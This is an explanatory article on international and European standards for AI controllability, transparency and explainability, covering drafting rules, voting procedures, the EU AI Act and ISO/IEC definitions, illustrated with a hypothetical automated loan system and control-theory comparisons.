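# Standards for AI controllability, transparency and explainability

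## What an AI standard is and who writes it

Controllability, transparency and explainability are properties that developers, customers and regulators look for in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system is controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in what it does. It is transparent if the people who need information about it receive that information, and explainable if people can understand the reasons for its behaviour. Since about 2020, standards committees have been writing documents that define these properties and advise on how to achieve them. Some drafts also make them requirements.

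The international documents come from two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The drafting rules in their joint *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2021) define a standard as a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Familiar examples specify paper sizes and screw threads.

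Under the same rules, a standard creates no obligation by itself, and committees may not write contractual or legal requirements into it. But a law or contract can create an obligation by referring to the standard. For example, a hospital could make conformity with a logging standard a condition of buying a diagnostic system, and the contract would then require the supplier to conform.

### Shall, should and can

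How much a standard asks of its users depends on a few verbs, to which ISO/IEC give fixed meanings:

- "Shall" marks a requirement. Anyone who claims to conform to the document has to meet it, without deviation.
- "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable. A user can decline it and still conform.
- "May" gives permission.
- "Can" states that something is possible, or that someone or something is capable of it. It asks for nothing.

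The sentence "The system shall record each handover", where a handover passes control from one operator to another, sets a requirement that a tester can check. If "should" replaces "shall", a supplier can leave the record out and still claim conformity. If "can" replaces it, the sentence only describes a feature. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, including laws of nature. The *Directives* give the example that fish must balance the salt and water in their bodies to stay healthy.

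A requirement also has to be objectively verifiable. ISO and IEC forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong", because two honest testers could disagree about whether a product meets them. They also prefer requirements on performance to requirements on design, so a standard for tables should set a stability test rather than require four wooden legs. Both rules are hard to apply to controllability, transparency and explainability. For example, "The explanation shall be understandable" can't be verified objectively unless the committee also names an audience and a test.

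### Kinds of document

A document labelled an International Standard has passed the fullest set of votes, but it need not contain demanding requirements. It can be a vocabulary, such as ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, or a taxonomy, such as ISO/IEC 12792 on transparency. It can also be guidance, written mostly with "should"; the planned ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight has "guidance" in its title. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and an auditor can check an organisation against them.

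A committee publishes a Technical Specification (TS) when an International Standard is not yet within reach, for example because support is lacking, consensus is in doubt, or the subject is still developing. A TS may contain requirements, and two competing specifications may exist on the same subject. The ISO/IEC document on explainability, TS 6254, is a Technical Specification. A Technical Report (TR) is purely informative and cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions.

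European harmonised standards differ from other standards in their legal status. The European Commission requests them to support an EU law, and following one brings a legal benefit once the Commission has cited it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, urged committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and suggested that dropping an unnecessary one may be more constructive than keeping it as guidance. The case for recommendations ("should") is stronger in a young subject, because a premature requirement ("shall") could lock in a poor method. However, a buyer learns little from a supplier's statement that it "follows" a guidance document.

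### The international committee

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, and its subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, provides the secretariat, and ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an open call for Americans to join. According to the records of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 agreed to ballot a project on explainability in 2020, projects on controllability and on transparency in 2021, and one on human oversight in 2023. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and had 48 under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards.

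The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 49 participating members, which must vote, 26 observers, which may comment and attend, and more than 800 experts. National bodies appoint most of these experts to the working groups that draft the standards, where they act in a personal capacity, not as delegates. A company's engineer may therefore write much of a draft that the engineer's country later votes on.

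Outside organisations take part as liaisons. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the European Commission among those with the fullest liaison status. They may comment, appoint experts and propose new projects, but they cannot vote.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards, has the same status. Its drafters use "should", "may" and "can" much as ISO/IEC do, as Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* sets out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) differs more from ISO and IEC. It is a government agency, and its best-known AI publication, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance that anyone can download free, whereas ISO and IEC sell most of their standards.

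### From proposal to publication

The procedural part of the *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the path below for an International Standard. JTC 1 has its own supplement to these general rules.

| Stage | Draft | What happens | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | Participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds in favour, and experts from at least five members in a committee of this size |
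| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | Experts write the text | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | All national bodies may vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
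| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | All national bodies may vote, over six weeks | The same two tests |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish within six weeks | |

Consensus here means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. The committee's leaders must hear objectors and try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but they may register the objection and continue the work.

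Each country has one vote, whatever its size. Abstentions do not count, and at the enquiry and approval stages, votes against a draft count only if they come with technical comments. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 vote for or against a draft and no other country votes, two-thirds would be 33 votes. But the double test also allows no more than 12 votes against, so the draft needs 37 in favour. A Technical Specification only has to meet the two-thirds test, so 33 votes would be enough, and a Technical Report needs a simple majority of 25. The specification also has a shorter route: a working draft, a committee draft if the committee wants one, and a single eight-week ballot. This makes it an obvious choice for a committee that agrees on most of a text but not all of it. A draft that fails at the enquiry stage can also continue as a specification.

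The abbreviation in front of a document's number shows how settled the text is. A committee draft (CD) can still change a great deal. A draft international standard (DIS) can also change, but it goes straight to publication if it passes and needs no technical changes. In a final draft international standard (FDIS), only obvious editorial errors can be corrected, and any other comments wait for the next review. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though this deadline can be extended once, by up to a year.

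### The European committee

Europe has a parallel pair of organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries (Euronews, 2025). They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. The committee includes people from large and small businesses, universities, consumer groups and campaigning organisations in more than 20 countries, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for national officials. In January 2025, a complainant questioned the Commission about the range of experts on JTC 21 and the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC, according to the European Ombudsman.

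National standards bodies can choose whether to adopt an international ISO/IEC standard, but they must publish a European Standard (EN) as a national standard. Under the "standstill" rule (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), they also may not issue a new national standard that departs from the EN. These obligations apply to the standards bodies, and companies do not have to follow the EN.

A standard that supports an EU law starts with a formal request from the Commission. A JTC 21 working group writes the draft, and the Commission assesses it. The draft, now prefixed "prEN", then goes to public enquiry, where each national body gathers comments in its own country and votes. A formal vote on a final text follows, after which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* rules out technical changes. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the *Official Journal*. Commission staff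 also sit in on the working groups, so the Commission follows the drafting of a standard that it requested and will assess.

To pass a European vote, a draft needs support from enough national members, and those members must represent enough of the population. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that JTC 21's draft on quality management met neither requirement at its first enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* sets separate approval criteria for standards that the Commission has requested, which follow from a 2022 EU regulation.

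The formal vote is becoming less common. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allowed the AI standards to skip it after a positive enquiry, as an exceptional measure. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication the default for all European standards from early 2027, unless the committee introduces technical changes after the enquiry. Skipping the vote saves months, but it means the decision is effectively made at the enquiry. When JTC 21 skips the vote on an AI standard, comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the next version, so a country that votes yes but asks for improvements will not see them in the first edition.

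### When Europe uses an international text

CEN and ISO have coordinated their work since 1991 under the Vienna Agreement, which they revised in 2001. IEC and CENELEC have a similar agreement, now called the Frankfurt Agreement. The aim is to avoid writing the same standard twice, and Danish Standards describes the approach in its slides as "international first". JTC 21 can adopt or adapt a finished ISO/IEC document, develop a text in parallel with SC 42, or write its own.

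The AI standards include examples of most of these. SC 42 leads a parallel project on event logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in which it and JTC 21 circulate the same draft. JTC 21 also put ISO/IEC 42001 to its members for direct adoption, but ETUC notes that nobody intends to harmonise it under the EU's AI law. A standard labelled "EN" therefore does not necessarily carry legal weight. JTC 21 wrote a separate quality management standard for harmonisation, EN 18286, which deals with the law's requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights.

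### What the AI Act adds

The law in question is the EU AI Act of 2024, whose most detailed technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, for example in hiring, education and law enforcement. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that ranks applicants with it is a deployer. Three of the Act's requirements matter most here:

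- Record-keeping (Article 12): a high-risk system has to be capable of logging events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Information for deployers (Article 13): the provider has to make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and has to supply instructions.
- Human oversight (Article 14): the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

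All three leave details open, such as which events to log or how much oversight is effective. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in those details, and the incentive to follow them is the presumption of conformity. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the *Official Journal*, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only those requirements. An authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence. A provider may also show compliance by other means, but it then has to make the whole argument itself. Following the standard is legally voluntary, though a small company without a legal department probably has little real choice.

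JTC 21 has planned a document for each of the three duties. In July 2026 Portail Qualité listed prEN 18229 in three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. No part has "controllability" or "explainability" in its title.

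## The three definitions and how they differ

The international documents divide the subject differently from the European drafts. They build on a shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), which sets out terms for other standards to use. Its part on trustworthiness has separate clauses for controllability, explainability and transparency, alongside clauses on robustness, reliability, fairness and other properties. An earlier technical report on trustworthy AI, TR 24028 (ISO/IEC, 2020), had already listed the three as different ways of reducing risk.

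The vocabulary's free preview ends before its definitions of the three terms, but other publications repeat them. ISO/IEC (2024) repeats the definition of controllability in TS 8200, a specification on that subject, and ISO/IEC (2025) restates the definition of transparency in ISO/IEC 12792. *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, gives the wording for explainability, and ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, uses the same wording.

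| Property | Whose property | Toward whom | What has to be possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controllability | An AI system | A human or another external agent | Intervening in how the system functions |
| Transparency | A system | Relevant stakeholders | Obtaining appropriate information about the system |
| Explainability | An AI system | Humans in general | Understanding the important factors behind its results |

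A stakeholder is any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, that it can affect, or that believes itself affected.

### A bank that lends automatically

Suppose a bank takes loan applications online, where people enter their income, debts and the sum they want. A machine-learning model predicts whether they will repay, and the system approves or declines each application within seconds. The bank pays out approved loans the same day. The bank bought the system from a software firm, so under the AI Act the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

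In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this system is automated because it works without human intervention under specified conditions. It is not autonomous, a term that applies only to a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A fully automated system can therefore still be controllable.

The loan system is controllable if a person or another system outside it can intervene, for example by pausing approvals or reversing a decline. A separate program that suspends lending when the day's total passes a limit would count. TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that performs the AI task and one that provides the control. A supplier could therefore truthfully call a system controllable even if no person can intervene. The definition also sets no limit on how slow or crude an intervention may be. Read literally, it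 covers almost any machine, because cutting the power counts as intervening in the system's functioning.

Transparency concerns information about the system, such as its data, its limitations and its designers' choices. ISO/IEC distinguish this from the transparency of an organisation, which concerns its activities and decisions. Test results for the bank's model come under system transparency, and the bank's reasons for adopting the model come under organisational transparency. The words "appropriate" and "relevant" leave much to interpretation, since an applicant, an auditor and a regulator need different information.

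The definitions also differ in their verb. The vocabulary requires information to have been "made available". When ISO/IEC (2025) borrowed the definition for TS 6254, the specification on explainability, it changed the verb to "communicated" and recorded the change in a source note. An earlier draft from March 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) had presented "communicated" as the vocabulary's own word. The introduction to ISO/IEC 12792 refers to stakeholders who receive information, but a later clause keeps "made available". A bank that posts a document on its website has made it available, but has arguably communicated nothing to an applicant who never sees the page. A committee that wanted to make transparency a requirement would have to choose between the two verbs, because each would require different evidence.

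Under the vocabulary's definition of explainability, the loan system has to state the main factors behind a result, such as large debts or an irregular income. ITI adds that an explanation should answer the question "why" without arguing that the decision was the best one, so a bank can adequately explain even a bad decision.

### From expressing factors to enabling comprehension

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) changes almost every part of the 2022 definition of explainability. The 2022 definition describes a system's ability "to express important factors influencing the AI system results" so that humans can understand them. Under the new definition, an explainable system "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

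Under the new wording, the system no longer has to provide the explanation itself. Suppose the bank's software prints only "declined", but an analyst can use charts and statistical tools to work out why it rejects so many self-employed people. The analyst's ability to do this counts towards explainability. ISO/IEC add in a note that explainability methods can help people reach their own interpretations, as well as producing explanations for them.

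The definition now refers to "a given human audience" instead of "humans", so whether the loan system is explainable depends on the audience. ISO/IEC illustrate this with a developer and a loan applicant. The developer can modify the system, so an explanation of its inner workings is useful to them, but it might mean nothing to the applicant. The applicant needs to hear about things they can understand and change.

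The new definition broadens what is explained from "results" to "behaviour", which covers any observable effect of the decision process, including statistical patterns across many decisions. Both definitions cover the question of why a system declined a particular application, but the new one better fits the question of why it declines twice as many applicants from one town.

The new wording is less strict in one respect. Factors that influence a result must have played a part in it, but "reasons" in TS 6254 include both rationales, which the system relied on, and justifications, which are sufficient grounds for a decision whether or not the system used them. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant that debts as large as theirs are enough to justify a refusal, even if the model had based its result on something else. This makes explanations less useful for exposing a faulty model.

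Both definitions remain in use. TS 8200 takes its terms from the vocabulary, which TS 6254 does not amend, so "explainability" still has its 2022 meaning in TS 8200. ISO lists two amendments to the vocabulary as under development, but they may not change the three terms. For now, a supplier that claims explainability "as ISO defines it" should say which document it means.

### The same words in other documents

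The US agency NIST, in its AI Risk Management Framework, separates transparency, explainability and interpretability, and links each to a question. Transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. For a declined applicant, the three answers might be:

- What: an automated system declined the application.
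- How: the model combined income, debts and loan size into a score, which fell below the cut-off.
- Why: the repayments would leave the applicant too little to live on.

TS 6254 does not separate "how" from "why" in this way. ISO/IEC acknowledge that some people call their concept "interpretability" and use "explainability" differently, but they decline to make the distinction. Orange describes interpretability as the aim that a target audience understands the system's behaviour, which is nearly TS 6254's definition of explainability. NIST assigns the "why" question to interpretability, while ITI, following ISO, assigns it to explainability. A bank that asks for "explainability" could therefore receive a description of the mechanism from one supplier and reasons written for applicants from another. NIST's framework does not list controllability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI,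 though its discussion of safety mentions the ability to shut down or modify a system.

Recital 27 of the AI Act treats explainability as part of transparency. Transparency also includes appropriate traceability, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of its capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights. Human control comes under a separate principle, human agency and oversight. The recital restates principles that an expert group drew up for the Commission in 2019. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties by themselves.

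ITI also defines transparency broadly, counting explainability, interpretability and disclosure as forms of it, even though it copies ISO's definition of explainability. In TS 6254, by contrast, ISO/IEC state that their concept of explainability does not include transparency, and they aim to help with legal requirements whatever a law calls them. To cover everything that the recital calls transparency, the bank would probably need documents on logging and explainability as well as one on transparency.

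ISO/IEC (2023) came to these properties from software engineering. Their standard 25059 is a quality model, a list of characteristics for specifying and evaluating an AI system. It treats transparency and control as matters of degree, where the vocabulary's wording suggests that a system either has a property or lacks it. It also has two terms for intervention:

- *User controllability*, which is part of usability, is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time.
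- *Intervenability* is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or a hazard.

A loan officer has user controllability if they can overturn a mistaken decline before the applicant goes elsewhere, and an engineer has intervenability if they can stop all payments during a fraud attack. Both measures take time into account, which makes a large difference. If the bank has to ask the software firm to pause the system and the firm takes two days to respond, the system may still pass the vocabulary's definition, but it scores badly on both measures.

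ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes the contrast differently, saying that the quality model emphasises the interface through which someone exercises control, while TS 8200 is concerned more with the functions that make control possible. The quality model refers readers to clause 5.12 of the vocabulary for a description of controllability, but in the published edition that clause covers machine-learning algorithms. The quality model also doesn't define explainability, though it mentions it alongside transparency in a note on reducing societal and ethical risks.

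### Three versions of the loan system

Under the ISO definitions, a system can have any two of the three properties without the third. Each version of the loan system below lacks a different property and has the other two.

| Version | Controllable | Transparent | Explainable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documented but impossible to halt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Possible to halt but opaque | Yes | Yes | No |
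| Decisions explained, data secret | Yes | No | Yes |

*Documented but impossible to halt.* The software firm publishes full documentation, and the model is a simple points table that any applicant can follow. But the system sends payments by itself, with no way to pause it or overrule its decisions. Suppose a large local employer closes. Bank staff can read in the documentation that the model ignores such events, and they can predict which new loans will fail, but they can't stop the system from approving them.

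Somebody could still cut the power, which would count as an intervention under the vocabulary's wording. But ISO/IEC TS 8200 has a more demanding test. It describes a controllable system as one that can accept a controller's instructions and carry them out, and a system that has lost power can do neither.

*Controllable and transparent but not explainable.* This time the bank can stop the system at once, and its officers can reverse any decision. The firm documents the training data and test results and publishes the model's millions of parameters. But nobody can work out why the model approves one applicant and declines another.

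ISO/IEC separate two meanings of "black box", a phrase people might use for such a model. With a *closed box*, software can obtain only the outputs. With an *opaque box*, the model's structure and content do not contain its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. This version of the loan model is open but opaque, whereas a secret points table would be closed but easy to understand once somebody obtained it. An opaque model can still be explainable if analysts can work out its reasons from outside, so the example assumes that they have tried and failed. The classification also depends on the ISO usage. Under Recital 27, explainability is part of transparency, so this system would fall short on transparency too.

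A lender can explain its decisions while keeping its data secret. Every declined applicant receives a clear and accurate reason, such as that repayments would take 48% of their income and the system approves similar applications below 40%. Officers can override the system. But the lender doesn't disclose where its data came from, how old they are, whom they leave out or how often the model is wrong. Each applicant understands the decision, but nobody outside the firm can judge whether the 40% limit is sound. It might be based on ten-year-old records that include hardly any tenants.

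This last version is perhaps the most realistic, because a law can require reasons without requiring much else. As Orange notes, US banks must give a reason when they refuse credit. Such a duty helps applicants respond to a refusal, but does not by itself give researchers the information they need to check the whole system for bias.

### How the properties depend on one another

In practice the properties overlap. Under TS 8200, a system is controllable only if it can show its current state to the controller. A stop button is of little use to an officer who can't see that the system has approved 95% of this morning's applications when it normally approves 60%. So controllability includes a small amount of transparency toward the controller, who must get the information while there is still time to act. The information need not include reasons, because the officer can see from the approval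 rate that something is wrong even if nobody yet knows the cause.

The more selective an intervention is, the more the reasons for the system's decision matter. The loan officer needs only a warning sign to halt all lending, but must know what the system relied on and whether it missed something to overturn one decline sensibly. ISO/IEC list the desire to keep human control and enable interventions as one reason users may seek explainability. One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to overrule an automated diagnosis that looks atypical. The loan officer is in much the same position, and without reasons can only redo the assessment from scratch or guess.

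Explanations can in turn depend on access to the system. TS 6254 has a clause headed "Transparency requirements" among the technical constraints on explainability methods. The heading suggests that some methods need more access than others. An outside researcher who can only submit test applications and read the decisions can use fewer methods than a developer who can inspect the model.

According to Orange, researchers have shown that an attacker with access to a model's predictions and explanations can use them to build a faithful copy. A firm that keeps its data secret but explains every decision may therefore reveal more about its model than it intends, which gives it a reason to explain less or to fewer people. Alongside their definition of transparency, ISO/IEC similarly warn that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements.

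Controllability can also partly make up for a lack of explainability. The original case for TS 8200, reproduced by the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative on AI standards, was that a system without a full explanation brings uncertainty, which makes controllability very important. In the more cautious published text, ISO/IEC write that controllability "can be important" for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour. They also call it important at every level of automation, without claiming that it matters most where explainability is missing.

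The cautious version is easier to defend. If approvals suddenly jump, the bank can halt the system first and look for the cause later. ISO/IEC make a similar point in the quality model, where they say better controllability helps when developers can't rule out unexpected behaviour that could do harm. But this only works if somebody notices the problem. A bad approval shows up when the borrower stops paying, though by then the money has gone. A wrong refusal is much harder to detect, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A model could turn away creditworthy people from one district at a steady rate for years, and an officer watching only the overall approval rate would see no reason to stop it. To find the problem, staff would have to compare decisions across districts or examine the reasons behind them.

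## Controllability as a matter of states, control points and handovers

In TS 8200, ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability. A system can be controllable if:

- it can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and
- it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A controller is an authorised human or other external agent that performs a control. A hacker who pauses the bank's lending is not a controller, because the hacker is not authorised. ISO/IEC take their definition of "control" from software engineering, where it means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any mismatch.

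ISO's catalogue entry, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), lists the 34-page specification at 159 Swiss francs. The free preview contains the definitions, the two conditions and some advice on states. Only the headings of the later clauses, which cover handovers, costs and tests, are public.

### States

A system state is a stage of a system's operation. The loan model's internal values can combine in too many ways to list, so its designers have to group them into a few named states. ISO/IEC describe this as a mapping from a continuous space of parameters to a discrete set of states. For example, any approval rate between 55% and 65% might count as "normal lending".

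ISO/IEC recommend that each state should:

- mean something in terms of the business
- last long enough for people to test it and act on it
- be observable by qualified people, for example through system logs
- be reachable through a defined set of operations.

The last recommendation is hard to apply to faults, because designers don't build in a way to cause them. A tester still needs to cause a fault, and could do so by feeding the loan system invented applications that raise the approval rate to 95%. The system might then have the following states.

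| State | What staff can observe | Safe or unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal lending | About 60% of applications approved | Safe |
| Paused | Applications queue and no payments leave | Safe, if the delay does no harm |
| Unexplained surge | 95% approved, cause unknown | Unsafe |
| Out of control | Lending continues after a pause instruction | Unsafe |

A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, and ISO/IEC expressly count uncertain states as unsafe. The surge is therefore unsafe as long as nobody can explain it.

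The definition is almost impossible to satisfy if taken literally. A pause delays honest applicants, and some may lose the house they were trying to buy. That is an unwanted consequence, so the paused system would not be in a safe state either. A committee that wanted to require a safe state would have to specify which consequences count and allow for systems that are dangerous to stop, such as a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

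Stability is the degree to which a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same over a given period. A system can therefore be stable but unsafe, as when a lending model rejects creditworthy people from one district at a steady rate. Such a model may even be operating as specified, if the specification is at fault.

An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for, or cannot execute, feasible control instructions. Recalling money that a borrower has already spent isn't feasible, so a bank can't call its system out of control just for failing to do that. ISO/IEC list broken communications and limited resources among the causes. For example, a server might be so busy with loan decisions that it never processes the instruction to pause. Loss of control alone makes a state unsafe, so that server is out of control even if every loan it approves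 is sound.

A system moves between states when some condition is satisfied, and an instruction from a controller is one such condition. The headings of TS 8200 divide a transition into its target, criteria, process, effects and side effects. For a pause in lending, these might be:

- Target: the "paused" state.
- Criteria: approvals stay above 80% for five minutes, or an officer gives the instruction.
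- Process: the system takes no new applications and deals with those already under way.
- Effects: no more loans go out.
- Side effects: applicants wait, and some go to another lender.

The process needs the most care because a badly timed halt could leave a borrower with a signed contract and no money, or leave the bank with a payment it has no record of. ISO/IEC define an "atomic operation" as one that a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. If the loan system treats signing, paying and recording as one atomic operation, a pause can come before or after it but not during it.

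### Control points and handovers

A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control. It can be a software function, a physical switch, or a component that receives signals. The loan system's control points might be a button that reverses one decision, a cap on loan size, a pause function, and a switch that disconnects the payment system.

The span of control is the subset of control points that serve a particular purpose. The span for correcting one unfair refusal is the reversal button, while the span for stopping money from leaving the bank is the pause function and the payment switch. Listing the span for each purpose is a good way to find gaps. For example, the bank may want to be able to return to last month's version of the model, but its staff have no control point for that purpose if only the software firm can do it.

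When control passes from one controller to another, the first releases a set of control points, which ISO/IEC call disengagement, and the second takes them over, which they call engagement. The process can be very simple for the user. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI product that operated websites on a person's behalf. The user took control by moving the pointer over the product's virtual browser.

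Handing control of a system to someone does not itself apply a control, such as stopping the system. An officer who has just taken over the loan system has not yet stopped it, so it continues to make 20 decisions a minute while the officer reads the screen.

The order of disengagement and engagement matters too. Suppose a program supervises lending overnight and an officer takes over in the morning. If the program disengages first, nobody is in control until the officer engages. If the officer engages first, both hold the same control points, and the program might restart lending that the officer has just paused. ISO/IEC note that engagement can include a confirmation. The program could keep control until it receives one, but if the confirmation got lost, the program would stay in control while the officer believed it had stopped.

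This is an example of the uncertainty that ISO/IEC say can exist on both sides of a handover. The officer may not know how many decisions are half finished. The system can record that the officer clicked "accept", but not whether the officer understands the situation, which is a matter for human oversight. ISO/IEC advise designing handovers to remove, minimise or mitigate uncertainty. The bank could freeze all decisions during the handover and show the officer a list of unfinished ones. If the handover takes two minutes, the freeze would delay 40 applicants each morning.

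### What a control costs

The cost of control covers the resources a control uses, such as time and energy, and its effects on the outside world. TS 8200 has separate clauses for the cost of a control and the cost of a handover. The AI Standards Hub's copy of the original proposal says that the cost of a handover "determines effectiveness of controllability realization". The published introduction says only that stakeholders "can consider" this cost.

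The main harm from acting late is easy to calculate for the loan system. Suppose it makes 20 decisions a minute and a fault causes it to approve 95% of applications instead of the usual 60%. Staff take 6 minutes to detect the fault and 2 minutes to hand control to an officer, who pauses lending at once. By then the system has made 8 × 20 = 160 decisions that the bank has to review. It has granted 152 loans instead of 96, so about 56 of them are loans it would usually have refused.

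Of the 160 decisions, 120 came before anyone noticed the fault. Halving the detection time would prevent 60 decisions, while halving the handover time would prevent 20, so a bank would do better to spend its budget on faster detection.

A more sensitive alarm detects faults faster, but it also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose a new alarm cuts detection time from 6 minutes to 2, which prevents about 28 of the doubtful loans in each real fault. If it also causes nine false alarms for every real one, and each false alarm leads to a ten-minute pause, the bank delays 1,800 applications to prevent those 28 loans. That may be worthwhile if the loans are large and the delays harmless, but the bank can only judge this if it has estimated the size of the loans and the harm from the delays.

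*Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes safeguards that let a central system stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds. A research job is a piece of computing work, such as training or testing a model. OpenAI's companion page, *Control Room*, measures the time from "a decision to intervene". *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, measures it from when the central system receives the stop instruction, and gives 35 seconds as the maximum. The two starting points would differ if a person's decision took time to reach the system.

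The figure doesn't include the time it takes to detect a problem. If the bank could halt lending 35 seconds after detection instead of 2 minutes, the loan system would make about 12 decisions after detection instead of 40. But it would still have made 120 decisions before detection, so the total would fall only from 160 to about 132. A customer can learn little from a halt time without also knowing the detection time.

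Monitoring also takes computing power. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman cited estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. ISO/IEC count monitoring as part of control, so control requires this extra computing power every day, even if the developer never has to halt anything.

### Two other meanings of controllability

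In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, controllability has a precise meaning that is older than any AI standard. The basic model is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers that describe the system's state, and u is the input that an operator chooses. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other state in finite time.

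The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced a test for this around 1960. The test places B, AB, A²B and so on, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, side by side in one matrix. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which means that n of its columns are linearly independent. B contains the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately, and the later terms contain the directions in which the system's own dynamics carry that push. If these directions don't cover the whole space, the operator can't reach some states.

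Two water tanks make a simple example. They leak in the same way, and one tap feeds them equally:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u  
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u

B is the column (1, 1) and AB is (−1, −1), which lies along the same line. The matrix [B AB] therefore has rank 1, but the system has two state variables, so it is not controllable. The operator can make both levels rise or let both fall, but cannot choose the difference between them. The tanks still meet both conditions in TS 8200, because the operator can see the levels and turn the tap, and the tanks respond. The conditions require only that instructions change the system's state, not that instructions can bring about every state.

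In other ways, TS 8200 covers more than the rank test. The rank test does not account for who is allowed to turn the tap, how quickly they react or how one operator takes over from another. It also allows inputs of any size, although the flow from a real tap is limited.

Control theorists treat the ability to see the state as a separate property, observability. If the operator can measure only y = Cx, the system is observable when a record of inputs and measurements is enough to determine the full state. The test has the same form as the one for controllability, with the requirement that the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CAⁿ⁻¹, has rank n. Transposing the matrices and swapping B and C turns one test into the other.

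The first condition in TS 8200 loosely resembles observability in control theory, and the second loosely resembles controllability. ISO/IEC thus uses "controllability" to cover both properties. The first condition is also weaker than observability, because a controller needs only enough information to act. A loan officer, for example, can halt lending without knowing the values of a million parameters. Nobody has a simple A and B to put into the rank test for a large machine-learning model, so a supplier who calls such a model "controllable" is almost certainly not referring to that test.

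In the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, controllability is the ability of the driver, or of others on the road, to avoid harm when a fault creates a hazard. Engineers rate each hazard's severity, the driver's exposure to it and its controllability, and the three ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements are. Controllability classes run from C0, the easiest to control, to C3, where fewer than 90% of drivers could be expected to avoid the harm.

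A system can be controllable under one definition and hard to control under the other. Suppose a car has a switch that reliably turns off its automatic steering, but a fault can send the car off the road within half a second. Under TS 8200 the steering system is controllable, because it accepts and executes the instruction to turn off. Under ISO 26262 the hazard would probably fall into class C3, because hardly any driver could react in time.

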